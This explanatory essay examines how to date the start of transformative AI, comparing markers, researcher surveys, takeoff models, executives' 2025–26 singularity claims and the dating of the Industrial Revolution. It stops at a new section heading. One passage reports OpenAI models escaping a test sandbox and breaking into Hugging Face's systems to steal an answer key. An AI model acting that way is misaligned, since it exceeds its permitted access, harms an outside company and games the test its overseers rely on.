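# Choosing a Start Date for Transformative AI and Judging Its Urgency

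## What a start date for transformative AI is, and why people want one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A start date for it is the year or month in which someone says that change begins. Some people put the date in the past, some in the present, and others in the future. They often disagree because some are dating the first machine with a certain ability, others the spread of such machines through the economy, and others the moment when wages, output or wars look different because of them. The observable event or threshold that fixes a date is called its marker, and a date without one is very hard to check.

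### The vocabulary

The term owes its usual meaning to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky was then helping to choose causes for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and he wanted a word for the size of AI's effects that left aside whether machines would have minds like ours. His rough definition is the comparison with the two revolutions. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which any of these developments would satisfy:

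- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

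Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for choosing a date because the item about jobs concerns what systems can do, while the rough definition concerns what has happened to the world. A system could meet the first years before anything met the second. The term also implies a bigger change than the everyday word "transformative" suggests. Some writers call a technology transformative if it matters as much as electricity did, but Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* is largely a warning that the organisation means something much bigger than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

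*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists rival definitions, from matching the mental range of a well-educated adult to automating nearly all AI research. Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. AI that greatly sped up one important science could transform the world while failing at most jobs, and an AGI that its developer kept in-house for legal or strategic reasons could change rather little.

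Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from one chosen level of capability to a much higher one, commonly from human level to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last. In a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, the length of takeoff depends largely on how fast AI can take over the work of AI researchers.

The word singularity is older than the argument now attached to it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying in the 1950s that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a singularity in human history, beyond which life could not go on as before. In a 1965 paper, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far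 surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, then combined the word with Good's argument. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics, described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality ...", and he held that without superhuman intelligence there would be only a glut of technical riches, not a singularity. Current usage is looser. Kahn (2026), *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* article on Silicon Valley's leaders, uses the word in a much weaker sense than Vinge did, for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up.

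Good's mechanism is one form of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Karnofsky's *The "most important century" blog post series* places this loop in a longer economic history. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas meant more food. In his example, there are eight units of food and eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. That gives 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, which feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas, and the next round is far larger. This older loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could produce ideas would restore it, because resources can buy more AI.

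### Past dates, present declarations and forecasts

The claim that the period of transformative AI began in 2022, the year OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, is partly about the past. It is wrong if the marker chosen for the start did not occur that year. If the marker is a change of pace, the claim is wrong if the data show no such change in 2022, or show a much larger one in another year. The claim is also a forecast, because it depends on how large AI's effects turn out to be. If progress stalled in 2027 and the effects ended up about as large as those of the smartphone, no period of transformative AI would have begun in 2022.

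Saying "it has begun" involves the same hidden forecast. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, introduced a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, in *Import AI 477* (2026), by calling it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". A declaration about the present is wrong if the condition it asserts does not hold today, so the speaker has to say what the condition is. Elon Musk did not do so when he announced the arrival of superintelligence that November. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and offered no specific evidence, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions. LeCun's example is decisive if superintelligence means beating people at everything, but irrelevant if it means doing mathematics beyond any mathematician.

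"It begins around 2028" is a forecast, but "around" gives no end date after which it would have failed. A critic had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines within thirty years for thirty years, so he used calendar years and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. The headline claim of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) is that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which cannot be proved wrong because "may" allows for every outcome.

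Forecasts with odds are hard to score. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his forecast but does not refute it, since he had allowed for that outcome. In 2016 Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which is even harder to refute. If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, a forecaster who said exactly 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and one who said "never" will have given it 100%. The evidence would then favour the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak. Only a long record of such forecasts could separate a good forecaster from a bad one, and Sarma and colleagues point out that no expert has such a record on AGI.

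### What people do with a date

The most obvious use of a start date is planning. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025). She said the EU had allocated 90% of its current budget from the start and had worked with flexibilities worth less than 4%. When governments negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026.

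She was also using the date to persuade. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the scientists thought her statement rested on technology executives' marketing and risked driving harmful policy changes. Her case for flexibility did not depend on the date being right, because a 24-year shift in official expectations between one budget and the next is itself a reason not to fix spending far ahead. But a near date is more persuasive in a speech than a wide range. There is no agreed test for "approaching human reasoning", so people will still be able to disagree at the end of 2026 about whether she was right.

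Legislators can plan for transformative AI without choosing a year for its arrival. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 set up a committee of senior defence officials, whose task, according to Lawfare, is to forecast AI development and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. The deadlines in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, are for the committee itself, which had to exist by April 2026 and must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

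Dates also let people compare forecasts, provided that the forecasts are about the same thing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain part of such gaps by distinguishing when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when its effects on society become measurable. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, although Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

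Historians also want start dates, but they use them differently from planners. Take an official who runs a country's vocational colleges and needs five years to change what they teach. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will do most clerical work by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2040. If she plans for 2040, her best single guess, she can start in 2035, but if the change comes by 2032, she will have trained several years of students for jobs that no longer exist. She may well decide to plan for 2032 and start in 2027, even though the change will probably come later. A historian of factory electrification already knows what happened, so he has no use for a 10% date. He can date the beginning to the first motors or to the later jump in output, whichever makes better sense of the records, and if he turns out to be twenty years off, he can correct the date in the next edition.

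### A century, a decade or a few years

How much a start date matters depends on the length of the period it opens. Karnofsky argued in 2021 that this could be the most important century ever for humanity, in either of two senses. In the weaker sense, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the stronger sense, whatever replaces them also builds a stable civilisation across the galaxy that lasts for billions of years. *Forecasting transformative AI* puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrived by 2100, Karnofsky thought the weaker outcome was at least 50% likely, and if that happened, the stronger one was also at least 50% likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a third for the weaker sense and a sixth for the stronger, close to the 15–30% he states for the thesis as a whole.

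Karnofsky considers the objection that, among so many centuries, ours is unlikely to be the most important. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so one picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Civilisation might last for billions of years, which would make the chance far smaller. He answers that this century was not picked at random. People now alive come very early in any such long future, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If humanity will probably launch a galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when that happens. He admits that other evidence still has to raise this probability by a factor of roughly 100.

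Part of that evidence is how young the field is. An Open Philanthropy study estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, using almost no information about AI except the effort so far and its failure to produce AGI. It counted that effort from 1956, a start date for the attempt to build AGI rather than for AGI itself. Karnofsky discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, though the study's figures are well below his own.

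A thesis about a century hardly needs a start date, since an error of three years is only 3% of the period. Karnofsky advised readers he had convinced not to rush to "do something" and then move on. The same error is 30% of a decade, and a two-year takeoff would be over before anyone noticed the mistake. The random-century objection is also stronger against shorter periods, because a randomly chosen decade is a tenth as likely as a randomly chosen century to be the most important one. Whoever names a decade therefore needs ten times as much evidence to reach the same confidence. The timescale also changes what people should do. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, observes that there is plenty of time for research if transformative AI is a century away, but that the world may need drastic action at once if it is two years away.

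### When it starts and how soon to act

The urgency of a response to transformative AI depends on how long the response takes and when it stops being useful. The start date may fall before or after that point, so it isn't enough to show whether there is time to act. Similarly, a traveller who flies in twelve weeks and needs a passport that takes ten weeks to issue has two weeks to apply, whether her holiday begins at the airport or at the hotel. If the passport took two days, she could wait for months. Some of the loudest claims of late 2026 are about urgency in this sense. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "how humanity acts over the next year" will greatly affect the world that follows. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt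 AI Race Grow*. Either man could be right about the year whether transformative AI began in 2022 or begins in 2035.

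## Deciding which event the date marks

Anyone dating the start of transformative AI should decide which event marks it before looking at the evidence, because that choice can move the date by decades. Two analysts who agree on every fact and forecast about AI can still name 2026 and 2098 if one is dating when AI writes most of the code at an AI company and the other is dating when machines could do every job. More data about AI will not resolve the difference, because the analysts disagree only about which event to date.

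### Capability, deployment and effects

The possible events fall into the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: a capability exists, it is widely used, and it measurably affects society. A new capability will probably exist first inside the company that built the system. The effects on society may include changes in national security and relations between states, as well as productivity and jobs.

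Each stage is hard to observe for a different reason. A company can keep a new ability secret for months, and even its own tests may not show how far the ability extends, since laboratory benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks. Deployment is easier to see. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but the number of users doesn't show how much they rely on it. Effects on society appear in official statistics, but only late and mixed with the effects of other events from the same years.

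The stages can also overlap. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* describes how, during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answer key. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, so an ability no customer had yet was already affecting another company's security. The harm was far too small to count as a transformation, but a much larger attack could happen in the same way.

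Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to capabilities and let policy on jobs and education follow observed economic effects. They are wary of using the computing power used to train a system as a marker. Officials can check it fairly easily, but it does not determine what the system can do, and a threshold tempts developers to stay just below it.

### How far the wording moves a forecast

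The research group AI Impacts has been surveying AI researchers since 2016, and its results show how much forecasts depend on the event being forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, with 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their forecasts gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. A smaller group answered a question about the full automation of labour, which the survey's designers considered logically similar, and gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

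The gap has narrowed since then, but it is still more than half a century.

| Survey taken in | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The most recent figures in the series come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. But the 1,580 researchers who took part answered before any of the AI models of 2025 and 2026 existed. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

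The difference between capability and deployment should not account for this gap. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording doesn't support them. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Neither question depends on whether anyone has built or bought the machines. And if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can already do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents put the date for occupations 56 years later. According to Portfolio, it is unclear why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the way of asking may contribute. One guess is that "task" makes people think of a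 test question, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse on a ward.

A forecaster who quotes 2042 without mentioning 2098 has therefore picked one of two answers to what looks like nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two sets of answers from the 2023 round and gets a median of 2073. The earlier analyses it lists give medians of 2047 for tasks alone and 2110 for occupations alone. Pooling stops people from choosing the answer they like, but the pooled year is of little use as a start date because nobody can say what event is supposed to happen in 2073.

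The wording matters much less for early dates than for medians. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and of machines being able to do every occupation by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the medians are 69 years apart. In the 2016 survey, the gap between the 10% dates was eleven years. An official who plans around a 10% date, as the one in charge of vocational colleges might, is therefore much less affected by the wording than a journalist who reports the median.

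On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and build up track records, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But Metaculus has to settle every question by criteria that people can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this makes the target narrower, and so probably easier to hit, than AGI as many people understand it. The forecast date may therefore mark a less important event than the one people had in mind.

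### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Takeoff needs a starting level, and Tom Davidson's is AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His takeoff ends when AI could readily do all of them. "Readily" matters here, because it excludes tasks that AI could take over only after a business had spent years reorganising itself. In 2023, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave these rough probabilities for the time from 20% to 100%:

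| Length of takeoff | Counting cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Counting only AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The takeoff is longer if one counts only AI research tasks, because Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be doing 40% of those in AI research, which he guessed would make AI progress about 1.8 times as fast. Counting from 20% of research tasks therefore puts the start earlier, when AI is helping less. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks in 2027, 20% of all cognitive tasks in 2030, and all of both in 2033. The takeoff then lasts six years if one counts research tasks and three if one counts all cognitive tasks.

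Takeoff durations from different writers are hard to compare for the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff moderate if it lasts months or years, but he measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's takeoff has ended by the time Bostrom's begins, and Davidson thought the period Bostrom measures would probably last less than a year unless humanity chose to slow down.

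Davidson's marker, the automation of a fifth of tasks, could date the takeoff decades too early. He observes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on farms, by methods that brought them nowhere near automating everything. AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks and then stall.

It is also hard to observe what AI could do, as opposed to what it is doing. In 2023 Davidson estimated this from AI's economic impact. He thought AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would be able to add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Since AI's impact was under $100 billion a year, he inferred that it probably couldn't readily do even 1% of them. This is a reasonable check when progress is slow. But he also expected that, if AI did what its developers intended, the world would take about ten years to go from using it in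 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, while its capability might go from 20% to 100% in three years. An observer relying on economic impact could easily miss most of the capability takeoff.

### When AI does most of the work on AI

Bostrom's own threshold, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, quotes his definition, a point beyond which a system's "further improvement is mainly driven by the system's own actions". He reasons from a simple equation:

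rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose people contribute 10 units of effort a year, the AI contributes one unit for each point of its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays at 10. An AI with 2 points gains (10 + 2) ÷ 10, or 1.2 points a year. The crossover comes at 10 points, when the AI contributes as much as people do and gains 2 points a year. At 40 points it gains 5. Growth speeds up smoothly throughout, so the crossover would not appear as a kink in a graph. If recalcitrance rose as fast as effort, growth would not speed up, even with AI doing nearly all the work.

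An invention can feed back into its own improvement and still be very far from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To get near the crossover, Google would need products that did most of what its staff need to do their jobs.

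AI companies now publish figures that bear on this marker, and the figures point to different dates:

- **Code:** At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports. By November it was above 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).
- **Effort:** OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in November 2026. That makes AI's share about 85%.
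- **Responsibility:** AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

These two companies have passed the crossover if the measure is code or effort, but Anthropic had not passed it in August if AI has to run most of the work. The companies reported all these figures themselves, and none measures how much each contribution improved the next model. An engineer who chooses the right experiment may contribute more than an AI that writes the thousands of lines of code needed to run it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also mentions research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete but OpenAI's GPT-6 fails. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Automating those projects would be a more demanding marker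 than writing code.

The crossover also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An AI company buys its chips and electricity from firms that still employ many people. *Superintelligence 6* models a project that starts a tenth as large as the rest of the world and draws on the world's help. This project does not reach the crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. Anyone using the marker should therefore say whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole supply chain, and use one measure throughout.

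### Economic doubling and the point of no return

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that needs no judgement about what AI can do. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

Christiano designed the test to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one, but the start of the four-year period can also serve as a start date. Suppose world output grows by 5% in 2031, and by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over the next four years. From 2031 to 2034 it grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.8, which is less than a doubling. From 2032 to 2035 it grows by a factor of 2.4. The takeoff would have started in 2032, but nobody could confirm this until the figures for 2035 came out.

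Hype alone cannot produce growth of 19% a year, so the test is very hard to pass by accident. But the most important events may not affect output at all, or may happen before growth speeds up. A government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove without raising output, and a company could build a dangerous system while the economy was still growing at 3% a year.

Because of this weakness, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 against using economic growth to date transformative AI. He proposed watching for the point of no return, after which people can do little to influence the outcome. This point may come before any visible upheaval. For example, a company that publishes a model anyone can download can't recall the copies. If criminals learned to misuse the model two years later, newspapers would date the disaster to the first attack, but the chance to prevent it by withholding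 the model would have ended on the day of publication.

The point of no return is probably the most useful marker for someone deciding when to act, and the hardest to observe, because locating it requires knowing what would have happened if people had acted differently. It also comes at different times for different people and institutions. A regulator may lose the power to stop a system when it is released, while the company that runs it can still switch it off, and a voter may have lost any say at the previous election. Anyone who names a year for it should therefore say whose influence ends and over which outcome.

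### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity". Shivam quotes him describing a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which means AI helping to make better AI, and conceding that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. His marker is an early form of the feedback loop. But it is easy to satisfy, since computer scientists have used software to write better software for decades. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Altman's marker can't give a start date without a threshold for how much AI must help.

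Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said on a podcast on 23 March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. He was referring to human-level ability, which a system could have without improving itself, though news reports list his statement among the declarations of a singularity. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He meant that the singularity had not happened yet, and he gave no test for when it would.

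Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* reports that Musk had made a similar claim in January. In July he cited recent cases of AI systems hacking outside computers and solving open mathematical problems. These abilities are impressive, but he named no threshold that they crossed, so it is unclear whether a similar hack in 2025 would have been enough. Three days after Musk's July post, Altman said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". This claim was much bolder than the one in his essay, and he gave no marker for it.

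In his lecture to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October, Clark defined the singularity as AI drastically increasing the pace of scientific and technical progress, until humans find it hard to keep up. He said the year's evidence had convinced him it had begun. He also quoted Vinge, whose marker was greater-than-human intelligence, though Clark's own argument concerns the pace of science. His examples, from mathematics, biology and robotics, are evidence that AI systems can do research, but they don't yet show that science as a whole has sped up. Clark himself expected that "in the coming years". By his own definition, he has good evidence in 2026 for the cause of a singularity, but most of the effect is still to come.

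When Musk announced superintelligence in November, he again gave no marker. Researchers disagree less about whether something has begun than about what has begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. Of those polled, 26.2% thought AI that can improve itself with little human help already existed, 22.3% thought AGI did, and only 5.9% thought superintelligence did. The first two figures differ by about four people, which means nothing in so small a sample. The drop to 5.9% is large enough to take seriously, although an online poll of 103 people is weak evidence about researchers in general.

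### Objections to the declarations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that Altman did not really believe the threshold had been crossed in July, because Altman had said in June 2026 that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong objection if the singularity means AI taking over its own improvement, since a company that expects to wait until 2028 for AI to do a significant fraction of its research can't already have AI doing nearly all of it. The objection doesn't apply to a claim like Clark's about the speed of science. Altman could answer that AI already does most of the work at OpenAI, but then he would have to explain what he expects to change by 2028.

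Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He then went through the usual definitions and argued that the world in mid-2026 met none of them:

- **Growth beyond human control:** People can still switch AI off, Marcus argued, and a person at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with ordinary safeguards missing. James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, drew the opposite conclusion from the same event and said that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus is right if control means being able to stop a system. Barrat has a point if it means getting the system to do only what one intended.
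- **A merger of humans and machines:** This is the sense of Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who made the term popular. Kurzweil dates human-level machine intelligence to around 2029 and the merger to around 2045. None of the executives was claiming that it had happened.
- **A future nobody can foresee:** Marcus doubted that forecasting had become impossible, but he offered no measure of how far ahead people can see, and the executives offered none either.
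- **Machines far beyond any human:** This is Good's sense. Marcus used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, and counted no more than two that AI could do. That is damaging to anyone who claims Good's threshold, though the count dates from the middle of 2026 and needs repeating as models improve.

Marcus also pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Such cases are evidence against the claim that AI has transformed the labour market, but only weak evidence about what the best systems can do. A firm may rehire because the software is expensive or because it bought an older model. Marcus expects no singularity this decade and doubts that our descendants will pick out a single moment.

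Other critics accept that something is under way. Bostrom told Business Insider that current systems show the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Crowcroft dismissed the executives' claims as "nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", but said that AI is slowly reaching the point where its improvements come mainly from coding and optimising itself. That point is very close to Bostrom's crossover. Crowcroft and Clark seem to disagree less about what is happening than about whether to call it the singularity.

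Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to the feeling of being at a turning point because, he told Live Science, the way ahead on an exponential curve always looks impossibly steep and the past flat. If an ability doubles every year, the coming year's gain always equals everything gained before, whether the ability is rising from 8 to 16 or from 1,024 to 2,048. People in either year could feel that theirs was the decisive one. Seth concluded that a singularity could be recognised only in hindsight. Bostrom similarly compared it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller may not notice crossing the event horizon.

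Seth's argument counters claims based on how steep the curve looks, but not evidence that the growth rate itself has changed, such as the faster progress since April 2024 that the research group Epoch AI reports. Some markers also depend on hindsight more than others. A company can measure this month whether AI wrote more than half of its code, while a marker such as unpredictability or the point of no return may be impossible to identify for years.

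Everyone who made these declarations stands to gain from them. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark help to run companies that develop AI, and Huang sells the chips. Talk of a singularity can attract investors, customers and staff, and Marcus thinks that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. Clark wrote in his newsletter that he both narrates AI's progress and helps drive it. His company, Anthropic, was more cautious in an account of its own research than he was in his lecture. According to Shivam, it wrote that its models still had large gaps in judgement when choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

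The speakers' interests do not make them wrong, and they see unreleased systems that their critics cannot. Critics have reputations to protect too, and Marcus has a bet. These interests matter more when the marker is harder to check. An auditor could check an executive's claim that AI wrote 90% of his company's code, but listeners have only his word if he says that we are in the singularity.

### Candidate years and their markers

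The table leaves out Christiano's test and the point of no return, because neither of them comes with a year.

| Year | Marker | Basis for the year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The public gets access to ChatGPT | Its release date | Large effects must still follow |
| 2024 | AI capabilities start to grow faster | Epoch AI's reported break in April | Other years may show similar breaks |
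| 2025 | AI gives early help in improving AI | Altman's essay | No minimum amount of help |
| 2026 | AGI exists | Huang's statement in March | Definitions of AGI differ |
| 2026 | AI does most of the work on AI | Anthropic's code and OpenAI's agent workdays | AI's share is much smaller if it has to lead the work |
| 2026 | AI speeds up science until humans struggle to keep up | Clark's lecture | Most of the speed-up is still a forecast |
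| 2026 | None stated | Musk's posts and Altman's podcast remark | Nobody can check the claim |
| 2028 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Tentative extrapolation of recent trends | The trends may not last |
| 2029 | Machines reach human-level intelligence | Kurzweil's forecast | "Human-level" needs a test |
| 2033 | AGI by Metaculus's criteria | Median forecast in early 2026 | The criteria set a fairly low bar |
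| 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% date in the 2024 survey | The wording of the question strongly affects the answer |
| 2045 | Humans merge with machines | Kurzweil's forecast | AI could transform the world without it |
| 2098 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% date in the 2024 survey | It should logically come no later than the date for every task |

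## How historians, economists and geologists date a beginning

People argued over how to date gradual changes long before they argued about AI, and the dates they chose depended on what they measured and how long they were willing to wait. Historians have put the start of the Industrial Revolution anywhere from the seventeenth century to the 1780s. American economists often announce the start of a recession when it is over or nearly over. Geologists spent some fifteen years preparing a start date for the age of human influence on the Earth, then voted it down.

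### The Industrial Revolution

Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford historian, did more than anyone to make 1760 the usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution. His *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England*, published in 1884, the year after he died, described the country in 1760 and the changes that followed. Machines took over spinning, landowners enclosed common fields, and competition replaced old regulations on trade. The date fits the inventions, since James Watt and Richard Arkwright patented their steam engine and spinning frame in 1769, better than it fits Toynbee's population figures. By his estimates, the population never grew by more than 3% in a decade before 1751. It then grew by 6% in each of the next three decades, by 9% from 1781 to 1791, and by 18% from 1811 to 1821. Someone using only these figures could have chosen 1751, when growth doubled, or 1781, when it began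 to climb decade after decade, but would have had little reason to choose 1760.

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economist W. W. Rostow dated the start of Britain's economic growth, which he called its "take-off", to 1783–1802. For a take-off, productive investment had to rise from 5% of national income or less to more than 10%. At least one manufacturing industry also had to grow fast, as cotton did in Britain, and the country's institutions had to be able to sustain the growth. This definition almost guarantees a short, dramatic beginning because it requires investment's share of income to double within two or three decades.

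In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British income per head grew by about 0.5% a year between 1800 and 1830, well below the 1.6% or so that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in 1962. Much of the difference came from the weight given to cotton, which was growing very fast but was still a small industry in the late eighteenth century. Suppose cotton output grows by 9% a year and all other industrial output by 1%. If cotton makes up 25% of industry, total output grows by 3% a year, but if it makes up 5%, total output grows by only 1.4%. Crafts also found that investment rose slowly, from about 6% of national income in 1760 to about 8% in 1801, and did not pass 10% until around 1820, which is too late for Rostow's dates to meet his own test.

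In 1992, Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson disputed the idea that slower growth meant a lesser revolution. They argued that national averages hide what happened in particular regions and industries, and that the figures largely miss the work of women and children. They had a point, because a weaver in Lancashire could lose his trade to machines while the national average barely moved.

The most recent work dates the shift of workers from farming to manufacturing more than a century earlier. A Cambridge team led by Leigh Shaw-Taylor collected occupations from wills, parish registers and censuses, and published the results in 2024 as *Economies Past*. Between 1600 and 1740, the share of working men in farming fell from about 64% to 42%, while the share making goods rose from about 28% to 42%. These were mostly weavers, smiths, shoemakers and other people working by hand, so the finding is consistent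 with Toynbee's date for the machines. It may even make the machines look more important, because if the share of men in manufacturing rose only a little after 1740 while industrial output multiplied, each worker must have been producing far more. The evidence has gaps, since wills over-represent the better-off and the early records contain little about women's work.

A start year for the Industrial Revolution is usable only if it comes with the data series behind it and, if that series is an average, the weights used. Averages of AI's abilities have the same weakness as indices of British industry. If AI gets better at programming very quickly and at nursing hardly at all, whether the average shows a take-off depends largely on the weight given to programming.

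### Recessions

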